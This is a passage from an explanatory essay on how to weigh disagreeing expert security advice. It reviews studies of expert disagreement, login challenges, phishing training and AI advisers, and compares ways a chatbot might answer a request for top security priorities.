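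Priority questions also tend to have more than two options. If a panel expects three pieces of advice to get 60%, 25% and 15% of the votes, and they actually get 40%, 35% and 25%, the second and third are both surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues have a version for several options, but it also assumes that people who vote for an answer are more confident in it than people who vote for something else. The method is therefore safest for factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether a given habit prevents break-ins.

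### What disagreement can prove

When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Pairs of physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time on HealthBench cases, so if every case has a right answer, the physicians were right at most 88.75% of the time on average.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that experts can be tested using only the totals of their answers. Suppose two experts each mark ten pieces of advice as a top priority or not. Expert A marks eight as top priorities and Expert B marks two, but we don't know which ones. If the correct list has five top priorities, B can have found at most two of them, or 40%. A rejected only two pieces, so A can have correctly rejected at most two of the five that don't belong, also 40%. A longer correct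 list lowers B's limit, and a shorter one lowers A's. So whatever the correct list is, the experts can't both be more than 40% right about the top priorities and more than 40% right about the rest.

Corrada-Emmanuel uses this as an alarm. The evaluator sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every rater reach it. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. Their totals showed that they couldn't both be more than 46% right on all three kinds of verdict. The same check could be run on two auto-raters that score security advice, but it can't detect when raters make the same mistake.

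The alarm may also go off because there is no answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that the logic can't distinguish between the two explanations. In the example with ten pieces of advice, A may have pictured someone with a free weekend and B someone with ten minutes. They may also use "top priority" differently, as did the experts who put 118 pieces of advice in their "top 5". In either case, both could be completely right about what they meant, and the 40% figure wouldn't measure their competence. The evaluator could describe one user, with a fixed amount of time and a stated fear, and ask both experts again. If they now agree, they were answering different questions the first time.

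## What outcomes can settle

A more direct way to judge advice is to find out what happens to people who follow it. If two experts disagree about whether two-factor authentication or inspecting links prevents more break-ins, counting break-ins could show who is right. Few such counts exist, partly because break-ins are rare and partly because experts often justify security advice with claims that no count could contradict.

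### Why advice is easier to add than to withdraw

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that when a thief guesses a password, we learn it was too weak, but no observation can show that a password is secure, because a thief might still guess it tomorrow.

Observation cannot refute the claim that a password needs at least eight characters to be secure, because no observation can establish that a shorter password is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a defender of the rule could still reply that he had been lucky so far.

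This means that evidence of a new attack can justify recommending another precaution, but years without an attack can't justify dropping one. Experts also can't use evidence to rank the recommendations. Herley asks whether it matters more that people don't write passwords down or that they change them regularly, and whether inspecting emails for suspicious links is a better use of effort than two-factor authentication. If each recommendation rests on its own untestable assumption, experts can only compare how plausible the assumptions sound.

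Experts can also mistake a sufficient precaution for a necessary one. Using a different random password for every account is sufficient to stop a theft at one site from spreading to others. But if it were necessary, someone with 100 accounts and no password manager would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising pi to 1,362 places.

Outcomes can test some claims about precautions. One successful attack refutes the claim that a precaution is sufficient. The claim that a precaution improves results is also testable if whoever makes it says in advance under what conditions the results should differ. "Security improves if people change their passwords regularly" is too vague, because its supporters can explain away any study that finds no difference. They can say that the attackers found an easier route, that the study was too small, or that the precaution matters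 only in an emergency. A better claim would be that, among people whose passwords have been stolen, those with two-factor authentication will lose fewer accounts within a year than those without it. That claim is wrong if both groups lose the same number.

Herley accepts that untested advice may still be valuable, but his argument overstates how hard it is to withdraw advice. NIST dropped its advice to change passwords regularly because of how people choose passwords, which researchers can study without proving that any password is secure. An adviser can also drop advice that takes too much effort for a doubtful benefit.

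Still, the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) reports that both people and chatbots are far more likely to suggest doing more than to suggest cutting back.

### Infected computers at a university

*Measuring Security Practices* monitored 15,291 laptops and desktops on a university's residential network for six months in 2018. The study used network traffic to work out which software each computer ran, how soon it installed updates and what kinds of websites it visited. A separate campus system flagged 4.5% of the computers for behaving as if they were infected with malware.

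The researchers found several habits associated with more infections but few recommended practices associated with fewer. Among Windows computers, 7% of those with antivirus software became infected, compared with 4% of those without it. This is poor evidence that antivirus software does harm. The university nominally required students to have it, so those without it were an unusual group, and most of the infections were by definition ones that antivirus software had missed.

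The results on updates show how such data can mislead, in this case by making updating look dangerous. Infected computers had installed Chrome updates sooner than clean ones. But when the researchers compared the same computers before and after infection, the average delay fell from 18.9 days to 14.2. At least part of the link therefore arose because owners updated faster after an infection.

Macs and Windows computers that became infected had installed system updates after about the same delay as those that didn't. This suggests that a delay of a few days makes little difference, which slightly favours experts who would only turn on automatic updates over those who want people to check for updates constantly. That conclusion is tentative, since the Mac comparison included only 57 infected computers. The finding also doesn't show that people can skip updates, because the comparison covered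 only computers that had installed some.

Browsing behaviour predicted infection better than security practices did. Computers running Tor were 2 to 3.5 times as likely to become infected as those without it. The researchers suggest that Tor users might take more risks, attract more attackers or run some other vulnerable program, or that Tor itself might have flaws.

The study covered mostly undergraduates and counted malware infections rather than stolen passwords, so it has little bearing on whether a password manager should come before two-factor authentication. A larger problem is that people who follow advice differ in many ways from people who don't.

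### What stops a thief who has the password

When a sign-in looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined how often this stopped hijackers in early 2018. The data included 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers targeting particular people. The table shows the share of attempts that each type of challenge stopped. A dash means there were fewer than ten cases.

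| What Google asked for | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tap "Yes" on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | – |
| The user's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Place of the last login | 100% | 10% | – |

These results come close to what Herley asks for, because they specify the condition (a hijacker has the password and tries to sign in) and the outcome (whether the hijacker gets in). They show that asking people to prove they have their phone stops far more hijackers than asking for its number, which phishers can trick people into revealing.

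Outcomes can also help determine how much effort to ask of users. In *New research*, Google's summary of the work, Thomas and Moscicki (2019) report that adding a recovery phone number gives users similar protection to full two-factor authentication. Users add the number once and then face a challenge only when a sign-in looks suspicious. For someone with very little patience, this may be a better first step on a Google account than entering a code at every login. Other websites may be worse at detecting suspicious sign-ins, so the result may not apply to them.

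Google gave each user the strongest challenge they could probably pass rather than assigning challenges at random, so users who got phone challenges may have differed from those who didn't. Doerfler and colleagues also counted an attack as stopped if the hijacker skipped the challenge or gave up, and some bots may only have been checking whether passwords worked.

The data help with the dispute over hardware security keys, which split the experts surveyed in 2024. No hijacker in the data got past a key. But only two of the targeted attacks were on accounts with keys, and the margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points. The better argument for keys is that they check the website's address and won't work on a fake site. Even if keys stop all phishing, they stop only about one more attempt in a hundred than phone prompts do. They matter more against targeted attackers, who got past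 one phone prompt in ten. Thomas and Moscicki estimate that one user in a million faces the "hack for hire" groups that charge about $750 to break into an account. An expert who recommends keys to activists and one who recommends phone prompts to everybody else could both be right.

Stronger protection can also lock out the owner. In one Google experiment, 38% of users didn't have access to their phone when challenged. But more than 97% of legitimate users got into their accounts within a short time, about as many as with passwords alone.

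None of these figures applies to an attacker who lives with the victim and can pick up their phone. Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues note in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure* that account break-ins are especially damaging when the attacker is physically or socially close to the victim.

### Phishing training at a hospital

Random assignment removes the problem of comparing different kinds of people. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation sent its staff fake phishing emails in eight monthly rounds during 2023. Employees who clicked the link saw one of five pages, depending on their randomly assigned group. One group saw only an error message. The other four got training, either as a page to read or as an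 interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or tailored to the email they had fallen for.

On average, the trained groups clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Without an untrained group, the organisation could have sent emails that were easier to spot towards the end and mistaken the drop in clicks for an effect of the training.

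The staff also took a general security course every year. Those who had finished it recently were no less likely to click than those who had finished it long before. The timing of the course wasn't randomised, but it depended largely on when people had joined, so it probably had little to do with how careful they were.

The training achieved so little partly because few people took it in. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but that may be because careful people are more likely to finish. People who completed more of the static training were, if anything, more likely to click.

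This trial and the Google data partly answer Herley's question about links and two-factor authentication. Suppose 1,000 people receive a convincing phishing email and, without training, 100 of them click and give away their passwords. Training that lowers the share who do so by 1.7 percentage points would save 17 accounts. Giving everyone Google's phone prompt instead of training would save about 99.

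The comparison is rough, because it combines two different populations and assumes that everyone who clicks also types in a password. But the gap is so large that even a large error wouldn't close it, which makes it hard to defend ranking link inspection above two-factor authentication for preventing account theft. According to HR Dive, the researchers recommended two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. The comparison doesn't apply to links that install malware, because a login code can't stop an infection. And because the trial tested training rather than inspection itself, people who inspect every link could still be much safer.

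### People do worse than the AI they consult

Even good advice may not help if the conversation with the person who needs it goes badly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of five levels of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be causing the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

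Three doctors revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four others listed the relevant conditions. Expert disagreement about what to do therefore could not have caused any failures in the study.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

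Information got lost at several points in the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out details the model needed. Across the study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations. When they did, participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

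Scores for written answers can be a poor guide to how well people do with a model's help. In a study by Bean and colleagues, the models scored above 80% on medical exam questions on some topics, while people using them scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. HelpBench and the test by Kim and colleagues both score what a model writes, so neither can show whether a person would act on the right part of it.

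The participants used models from 2024, and they were reading about symptoms rather than feeling them. Newer models may ask better questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 medical scenarios in response to a report that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That evaluation had made the model pick one of four letters and had not let it ask questions. The researchers argue that this is nothing like how people use a health chatbot, so they also tried messages written as a patient might write them. Their criticism of exam-style tests is fair, but a researcher imitating a patient may still include details that a real patient would leave out.

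### Following advice without benefiting from it

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, three-quarters of people said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but the advice group did not feel better than people who had talked to the chatbot about hobbies. The researchers combined several questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored slightly lower than the hobby group, and two to three weeks later there was no detectable difference.

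People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than people who ignored it, but the pattern was at least as strong in the comparison group, which received suggestions about hobbies. The difference therefore doesn't prove that the advice worked. People who are ready to make changes may both follow more advice and feel better anyway.

The trial also varied how the chatbot gave advice. Giving it personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, while telling it to give more actionable advice had no clear effect. People were more likely to follow advice from conversations that contained more of it. This doesn't rule out advice overload, because the researchers didn't control how much advice each person got, and someone who hears more suggestions has more chances to follow at least one.

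Well-being after three weeks is a demanding test of advice about, say, changing careers. The hobby group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial didn't test whether AI advice is better than no conversation. A purpose-built system might improve well-being more. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an app called Flourish, reports preliminary evidence that the app improved users' well-being over a semester.

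Expert ratings wouldn't have predicted the British result. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI answers above the most popular advice on Reddit, including on effectiveness. They also preferred GPT-4o, the model in the British trial, to the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure. The two studies used different questions, so they don't contradict each other, but experts can evidently rate a model's answers highly even if its advice does little measurable good.

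### A trial of security advice

The same approach could test how an AI should present security advice. Researchers would randomly give each participant one of three things:

- a ranked list of five pieces of advice
- an unranked list of 30
- a conversation with a chatbot that asks about the person's devices, worries and available time before it recommends anything.

After a year, the researchers would check which precautions people were still using and whether anyone had broken into their accounts or devices. They would need settings and account records as well as questionnaires, because people may exaggerate how much advice they followed, and those who learned more about security might notice more break-ins. A fourth group given no advice would show whether any of the other three benefited from theirs, but three groups are enough to show the difficulty.

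The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of people in each group who have the outcome. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose 30% of people with the long list adopt an important precaution, compared with 50% of people with the short one. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 91 people per group, a trial that a university department could run.

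A difference in break-ins is much harder to detect. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2017) reports that more than 15% of internet users say someone has ever taken over one of their email or social media accounts. Spread over a decade or so of use, that suggests a yearly risk of very roughly 1%. If that is the risk without the precaution, and the precaution halves it, the long-list group's average risk is 0.85% with 30% adoption, and the short-list group's is 0.75% with 50% adoption. The trial would need about 124,000 people per group to detect that difference of 0.1 percentage points.

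The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk.

| Yearly risk without the precaution | People needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11,500 |
| 1% | 124,000 |
| 0.37% (Herley's figure for phishing) | 338,000 |
| 1 in a million (hack for hire) | 1.25 billion |

These figures are optimistic because comparing three groups with each other takes three tests, and each could produce a false result by chance. Correcting for this, as Ho and colleagues did when planning their comparisons, raises the requirement at 1% risk to about 166,000 people per group, or about half a million in total. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for one session. At that rate, the payments alone would exceed £1.1 million, not including a year of follow-up.

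A 20-point difference in adoption is also a generous assumption, since personal details raised advice-following by only about four points in the British trial. If the short list raised adoption from 30% to 34%, each group would need about 3.3 million people.

The trial could be smaller if it recruited people at higher risk, such as those whose passwords have just leaked. Alternatively, a small trial could measure how many people adopt a precaution, and data like Google's could be used to estimate how many break-ins this prevented. The second method assumes that a precaution works as well for people who needed persuading as for those who already used it. That may be wrong, but the method is far cheaper than following half a million people.

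Large companies could run the full trial. Over two months in the summer of 2017, Google showed extra login challenges at 300,000 randomly chosen sign-ins. An email provider could send its users different lists and count hijacked accounts, and an insurer that covers online fraud could send different lists and count claims. But each would see only part of the harm, and a company that sells security products would have a stake in the result.

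Whoever runs the trial also has to choose which harms to count. The short list might prevent more account thefts, while the long one, which has room for advice on backups, might save more family photos. Counting thefts and lost photos could not settle which result is better.

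## How an adviser should answer

Nobody has run the full trial, but people want advice now. If someone asks, "What three things should I do first to stay safe online?", an adviser could give one ranked list, give only the advice most experts share, explain how the experts disagree, ask about the person's situation, or pass on what a named authority recommends.

### Four criteria that conflict

The three Google researchers who collected 152 pieces of advice from experts in 2014 later proposed four criteria for good general advice. It should be effective, making the people who follow it safer. It should be actionable, meaning people can remember it and carry it out without special skill or too much disruption. It should be consistent with the other advice people hear, worded similarly each time, and change little over the years. It should also be concise, with as few pieces of advice as possible.

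Concise advice is often hard to act on. "Use HTTPS" is short, but the reader has to know what HTTPS is and how to check for it. "Look for the padlock before you enter your card number" is easy to follow, but it covers only one situation, and covering the others takes more advice.

Effective advice can't always stay consistent. Ortloff and colleagues point out that the browser padlock became a poorer guide to safe sites once phishing sites began using HTTPS too. Continuing to recommend it is now less effective, but an adviser who drops it contradicts what people have heard for years.

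The biggest conflict is between giving everyone the same advice and giving each person advice that suits them. Any single rule about keeping passwords in a notebook, for example, will be wrong for some people. The Google researchers wanted a message for public awareness campaigns, which can't adapt to each reader, but they also wondered whether advisers should write different advice for different audiences. Ortloff and colleagues lean further toward tailoring advice, and suggest looking for what matters most to particular groups instead of one best set for everybody.

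The case for uniform advice is weaker for a chatbot than for a poster, because a chatbot can ask who it is advising. It should still give the same advice to two people in the same situation.

### One ranked list

> Get a password manager and use it to create new passwords for your email and bank. Then turn on two-factor authentication for both. Then set your phone and laptop to update automatically.

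This gives the person exactly what they asked for. It is short, they can start at once, and they will have done something useful even if they stop after the first step.

The order looks more certain than it is. An adviser can be almost sure that all three steps are worth taking and still have little idea which should come first. A reader who sees only the list can't tell that the adviser is less sure of the order than of the steps, and may think a friend who starts with updates is doing it wrong.

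For most people this matters little. If experts' estimates for the three steps are close, starting with any of them has low regret, meaning that no expert would consider it much worse than the best choice. The objection is much stronger when the person's circumstances would change which steps belong on the list, and they can't tell from a confident list that this could happen.

### Only what most experts share

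> Most security experts would put automatic updates, a different password for every account and two-factor authentication near the top of their lists, but they disagree about what comes next.

This is nearly the same advice as the ranked list, because the experts' shared core happens to contain about three things. The two approaches would differ much more if the person had asked for ten things or only one.

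The surveys of experts support this answer better than any particular order. But experts can share a mistake. Frequent password changes were common advice around 1999, so an adviser who followed this approach then might well have recommended them. The shared core also mostly protects against a distant stranger, because most experts have that attacker in mind. Checking factual claims against evidence would catch some of the shared mistakes but wouldn't make the core suit someone with an unusual attacker.

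Holding back the disputed advice could also lead people to take the rest more seriously. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested something similar with 455 people who made eight financial decisions each. In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it showed "No advice available" on two of them, and participants had read that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. Both groups then got advice on the last two decisions.

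Among people who rated their financial skills highly, the share who switched to the AI's recommendation rose from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Someone who asks a chatbot for three basic security steps probably belongs to the second group, so these results only weakly support saying less. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas an adviser who sticks to the shared core leaves things out for a reason.

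### Laying out the disagreement

> Experts agree on automatic updates and two-factor authentication. For the third step, those who worry most about stolen accounts would choose a password manager, while those who worry most about lost photos and documents would choose backups.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for answers like this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, which discusses how AI models could serve people with different values. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers is the Overton window, a term from political science. An "Overton-pluralistic" model presents the whole set instead of picking one answer. They name advice as a natural use because models often give it confidently but inconsistently, and they hope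 that seeing several answers will encourage people to think before they choose.

Sorensen and colleagues' definition allows an answer to count as reasonable simply because it is popular. This is a weakness for security advice, since regular password changes could have counted as reasonable for years after the evidence turned against them. They recognise the danger of false balance and suggest showing how much support or certainty each answer has. In a factual dispute, the adviser would need to show the evidence as well as how many people hold each view, because the evidence may contradict the more popular answer.

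Later researchers turned the proposal into a measurement. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had 1,208 Americans write down their views on questions such as gun control and rate how well answers from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped participants by which of each other's statements they agreed with. A view counts as covered if the people who hold it give the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5, and

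coverage = number of views covered / number of views in the window.

On average, the models covered 39% of the views, and only 69% of the views were covered by at least one of the eight models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

When experts disagree about security priorities, the measure can give different results depending on whether it counts views or experts. Suppose half the experts would start with a password manager, 30% with two-factor authentication and 20% with updates. An answer that mentions only the password manager covers a third of the views but half of the experts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report both versions, and the one weighted by the number of experts seems more sensible when many of the views are held by only one expert each.

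Coverage also rewards length. An answer that listed all 152 pieces of advice from the 2014 survey would cover nearly every expert's view and be useless to the person who asked. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* and measure approval instead. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive political issues. Some answers took one side, and others gave a short paragraph to each. The two sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally, and average approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that took the reader's own side. People evidently don't mind hearing the other view if it is brief. But the participants didn't have to act on the answers, so their approval doesn't show that they would have known what to do next.

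An adviser also has to decide whose views belong in the window. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works. Only four tested coverage of a range of views against a clearly defined group of people, and all four used a general population. They also warn that a model can produce many different answers that few real people hold. For security advice, it is sensible to take the range of factual views from experts and the range of fears from users.

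The most serious complaint about laying out the disagreement is that it gives the problem back to someone who asked for help because they couldn't solve it. That is fair when the dispute is technical, since few people can judge whether phone prompts are safer than text messages. An adviser who knows the evidence should just tell them which is safer. But in the sample answer above, the adviser asks the person only whether stolen accounts or lost photos would be worse, and they can answer that better than any expert.

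### How far to move toward someone who disagrees

An adviser with its own view also has to decide how much less confident to be when other experts disagree. Philosophers discuss this with the example of two friends who are equally good at arithmetic and work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Conciliationists think both should become much less confident, because neither has any independent reason to think the other made the mistake. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that the quality of the reasoning counts too, so the friend who added correctly has better grounds and needn't lose as much confidence.

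A numerical example illustrates the conciliationists' case. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, either the first is right and the second wrong (0.8 × 0.2) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.8). These are equally likely, so each adviser's confidence should drop from 80% to 50%.

That calculation applies only if the two are equally reliable on the question. An adviser who knows why NIST dropped regular password changes has reason to think that an expert who still recommends them is mistaken. A compromise, such as recommending a change every two years, would please both sides without helping anyone.

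The argument for moving one's view also fails when the disagreement is about values. Someone who dreads losing their photos isn't making a mistake just because another person wouldn't mind losing theirs. An adviser should therefore lower its confidence when equally informed experts disagree about how well a precaution works. When the experts disagree about which loss is worse, it should find out what the person it is advising cares about.

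### Asking first

> Are you worried about anyone in particular, such as an ex or someone you live with? What would be worst to lose: money, photos or privacy? And how much time do you have for this?

These three questions cover many of the reasons experts' lists differ. People often leave such details out of their first message. In their medical trial, Bean and colleagues found this in over half of the transcripts they read. Someone who lives with an abuser, for example, may not realise that this changes the advice.

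Answering questions also takes effort, and some people will give up before they get any advice. Others won't want to tell a chatbot about an abusive partner, especially if that partner might read the conversation.

Personal details can make advice more persuasive without making it better. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three stocks that were about equally good investments, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The AI recommended a ranking that the researchers had chosen in advance, regardless of the person's circumstances. For half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their age, values and other details, but kept the same recommendation and evidence. Of this group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The people who received tailored arguments noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced,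 but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy than the others did.

In this experiment, personal details changed only the sales pitch. An adviser who asks questions should let the answers change the recommendation and tell the person how they changed it. For example, saying "You said losing photos would be worst, so I've put backups first" gives the person a chance to object.

Asking questions can also narrow the advice too much. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals their own belief. A person who says antivirus software matters most may then hear little about anything else. An adviser should therefore ask about people's circumstances and fears rather than which precaution they think is best.

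### Passing on an authority's advice

> The Hacklore campaign, whose open letter more than 80 security professionals have signed, recommends automatic updates, multi-factor authentication and a password manager.

The person can look this up, argue with it and see when it changes. If the advice is wrong, a named person is responsible for it. The adviser also avoids inventing its own ranking.

But authorities disagree, as the US agencies do about airport Wi-Fi, so the adviser still has to choose one. In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which of two experts to trust: the arguments the experts make to each other, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their track records.

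Counting supporters is less useful than it looks, because experts who merely repeat one another add nothing. Suppose one expert says a precaution works and three say it doesn't, and each is right 80% of the time. If all four judged independently, the odds against the lone expert would be

(0.2 × 0.8³) / (0.8 × 0.2³) = 16 to 1.

If all three had copied one old guideline, they would count as one expert and the odds would be even. Security experts read many of the same guidelines, so the odds in a real dispute are probably somewhere in between, and a novice is unlikely to be able to work them out.

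Goldman is more optimistic about track records. Someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse happened on the predicted day. Security advice is rarely this easy to check, because hardly anyone learns which precaution prevented a theft. Novices must then judge authorities by their interests, arguments and credentials, and an AI could help by finding out who pays each authority and what reasons it gives. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* adds a test that a novice can apply, which is whether experts refuse to acknowledge mistakes or face social pressure from colleagues. If so, it can be right to reject their claims. NIST does well on this test, since it reversed common advice on password changes and explained why.

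A link to an authority helps only people who open it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less. The correlation was modest (−0.29), but it suggests that the people who most need to check are somewhat less likely to do so.

### What people do when they see disagreement

All five approaches assume that people will respond sensibly to agreement and disagreement. Experiments with AI advice give mixed support for that.

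Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that had assessed each car's photos and its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the AI more, even when it was wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference to their decisions.

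Trusting agreement is usually a good habit, because independent assessments that agree are more often right. The researchers deliberately removed that connection in the laboratory, but advice on regular password changes shows that it can fail elsewhere too. A chatbot that says "all experts agree" may stop people from asking why they agree.

Separate advisers have a bigger effect. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. In one task, participants guessed from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows how participants responded when they had first disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel.

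| What participants did | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched when the majority was right | 90% | 46% |
| Kept their answer when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |

A single dissenter made people much better at resisting bad advice and much worse at accepting good advice. This was mostly because people followed the panel less, though Tsuchiya and Baba are right that dissent also relieved pressure to conform. People still answered slightly more accurately with three AIs than with one in this task (73.7% against 70.6%). When five AIs split three to two, the advice didn't clearly improve results in any of the three tasks, and some participants described disagreement as confusing. A bare majority is also less reliable than a large one, so there may have been little to gain from the advice.

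How the adviser words its doubts may matter too. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's use of first-person uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people less likely to over-rely on it when looking up facts. None of these experiments tested disagreement about priorities, and questions about cars and incomes have right answers. Still, they suggest that just saying that experts disagree will either have no effect or make people discount everything. Mishra and colleagues recommend telling people what a disagreement means for the advice, and an adviser on security can do that by tying each option to a reason the person recognises.

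The approaches can also be combined:

> I recommend setting your phone and laptop to update automatically, and turning on two-factor authentication for your email and bank. Then I'd add a password manager if stolen accounts worry you most, or back up your photos if losing them would be worse. If you're afraid of someone who can get at your devices, I recommend contacting a domestic abuse service from a device they can't reach before you change anything.

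This answer starts with the advice experts agree on and mentions only the disagreement that the person can settle. Its last sentence partly replaces a question, without asking anyone to disclose anything, and addresses the kind of danger that most models in HelpBench missed. Including that sentence makes the answer longer for the great majority who don't need it, but this seems justified because those who do need it could be in physical danger. Nobody has tested whether they would act on it.

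### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's first Model Spec, a May 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes of answering under uncertainty. From best to worst, they were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works for questions of fact. For a question about priorities, it supports being confident that each step is useful but hedging about the order, because only the usefulness of each step has a clearly right answer.

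Anthropic asks its Claude models, in the constitution it published for them in January 2026, to match their uncertainty to the evidence, even where that conflicts with official bodies, so they can't simply defer to a named authority. It also asks them to respect people's ability to reach their own conclusions, and notes that a model talking to so many people could have an outsized effect by nudging them toward its views.

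When Meta released Llama 4, it said it wanted the model to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue", as Poole-Dayan and colleagues report. Such statements are mainly about politics, and hardly anyone would call backups contentious. They are also hard to check from outside. Stray and colleagues complain that the companies' own tests of neutrality are proprietary, cover only the American left and right, and don't measure what people think of the answers.

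### One order for millions

A chatbot that puts the same step first for everybody resembles a very successful awareness campaign. People remember a message better when they hear it repeatedly in the same form, and relatives who have set up the same thing can help each other. In a related argument about politics, Stray and colleagues would prefer one AI source that everyone trusts to several that opposing groups trust separately.

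The danger is that everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose 100 million people ask for advice, and each adviser has a 20% chance of putting something useless first. The table compares one adviser serving everyone with ten advisers who each serve 10 million and make mistakes independently.

| | One adviser | Ten independent advisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of people misled | 20 million | 20 million |
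| Chance that nobody is misled | 80% | 11% |
| Chance that everybody is misled | 20% | 1 in 10 million |

The average harm is the same, so variety isn't automatically better. Variety helps if a shared mistake does more damage per person than a scattered one, and in security it often would. Criminals put more work into a weakness that millions of people share. When antivirus software became popular, for example, they began selling fake versions of it. A shared mistake is also harder to notice, because no group received different advice to compare it with.

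Real advisers aren't independent, however. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites a study that found similar political biases in models from different companies. If the same holds for security advice, someone who asks a second chatbot may hear the first one's mistake again.

A company can correct a chatbot's advice much faster than a government can replace its leaflets. But people who have already acted on the old advice may never ask again. Ortloff and colleagues warn that habits are hard to undo once organisations have made them compulsory, as they did with regular password changes.

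To spread the risk, a model could give each answer as often as a chosen population would, which Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism. If 20% of experts would start with updates, the model would tell 20% of users to do so. This would knowingly give some users worse-supported advice when the question is one of fact. If the question is about values, asking the user a simple question would work better than choosing an answer at random.

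Choosing a recommendation at random makes more sense when experts are evenly split on how well two precautions work and nothing about the person favours either. A provider could then recommend one precaution first to half of its users and the other first to the rest, and compare how many accounts in each group get hijacked. It would have to tell users about the experiment and give the same answer to anyone who asked twice.
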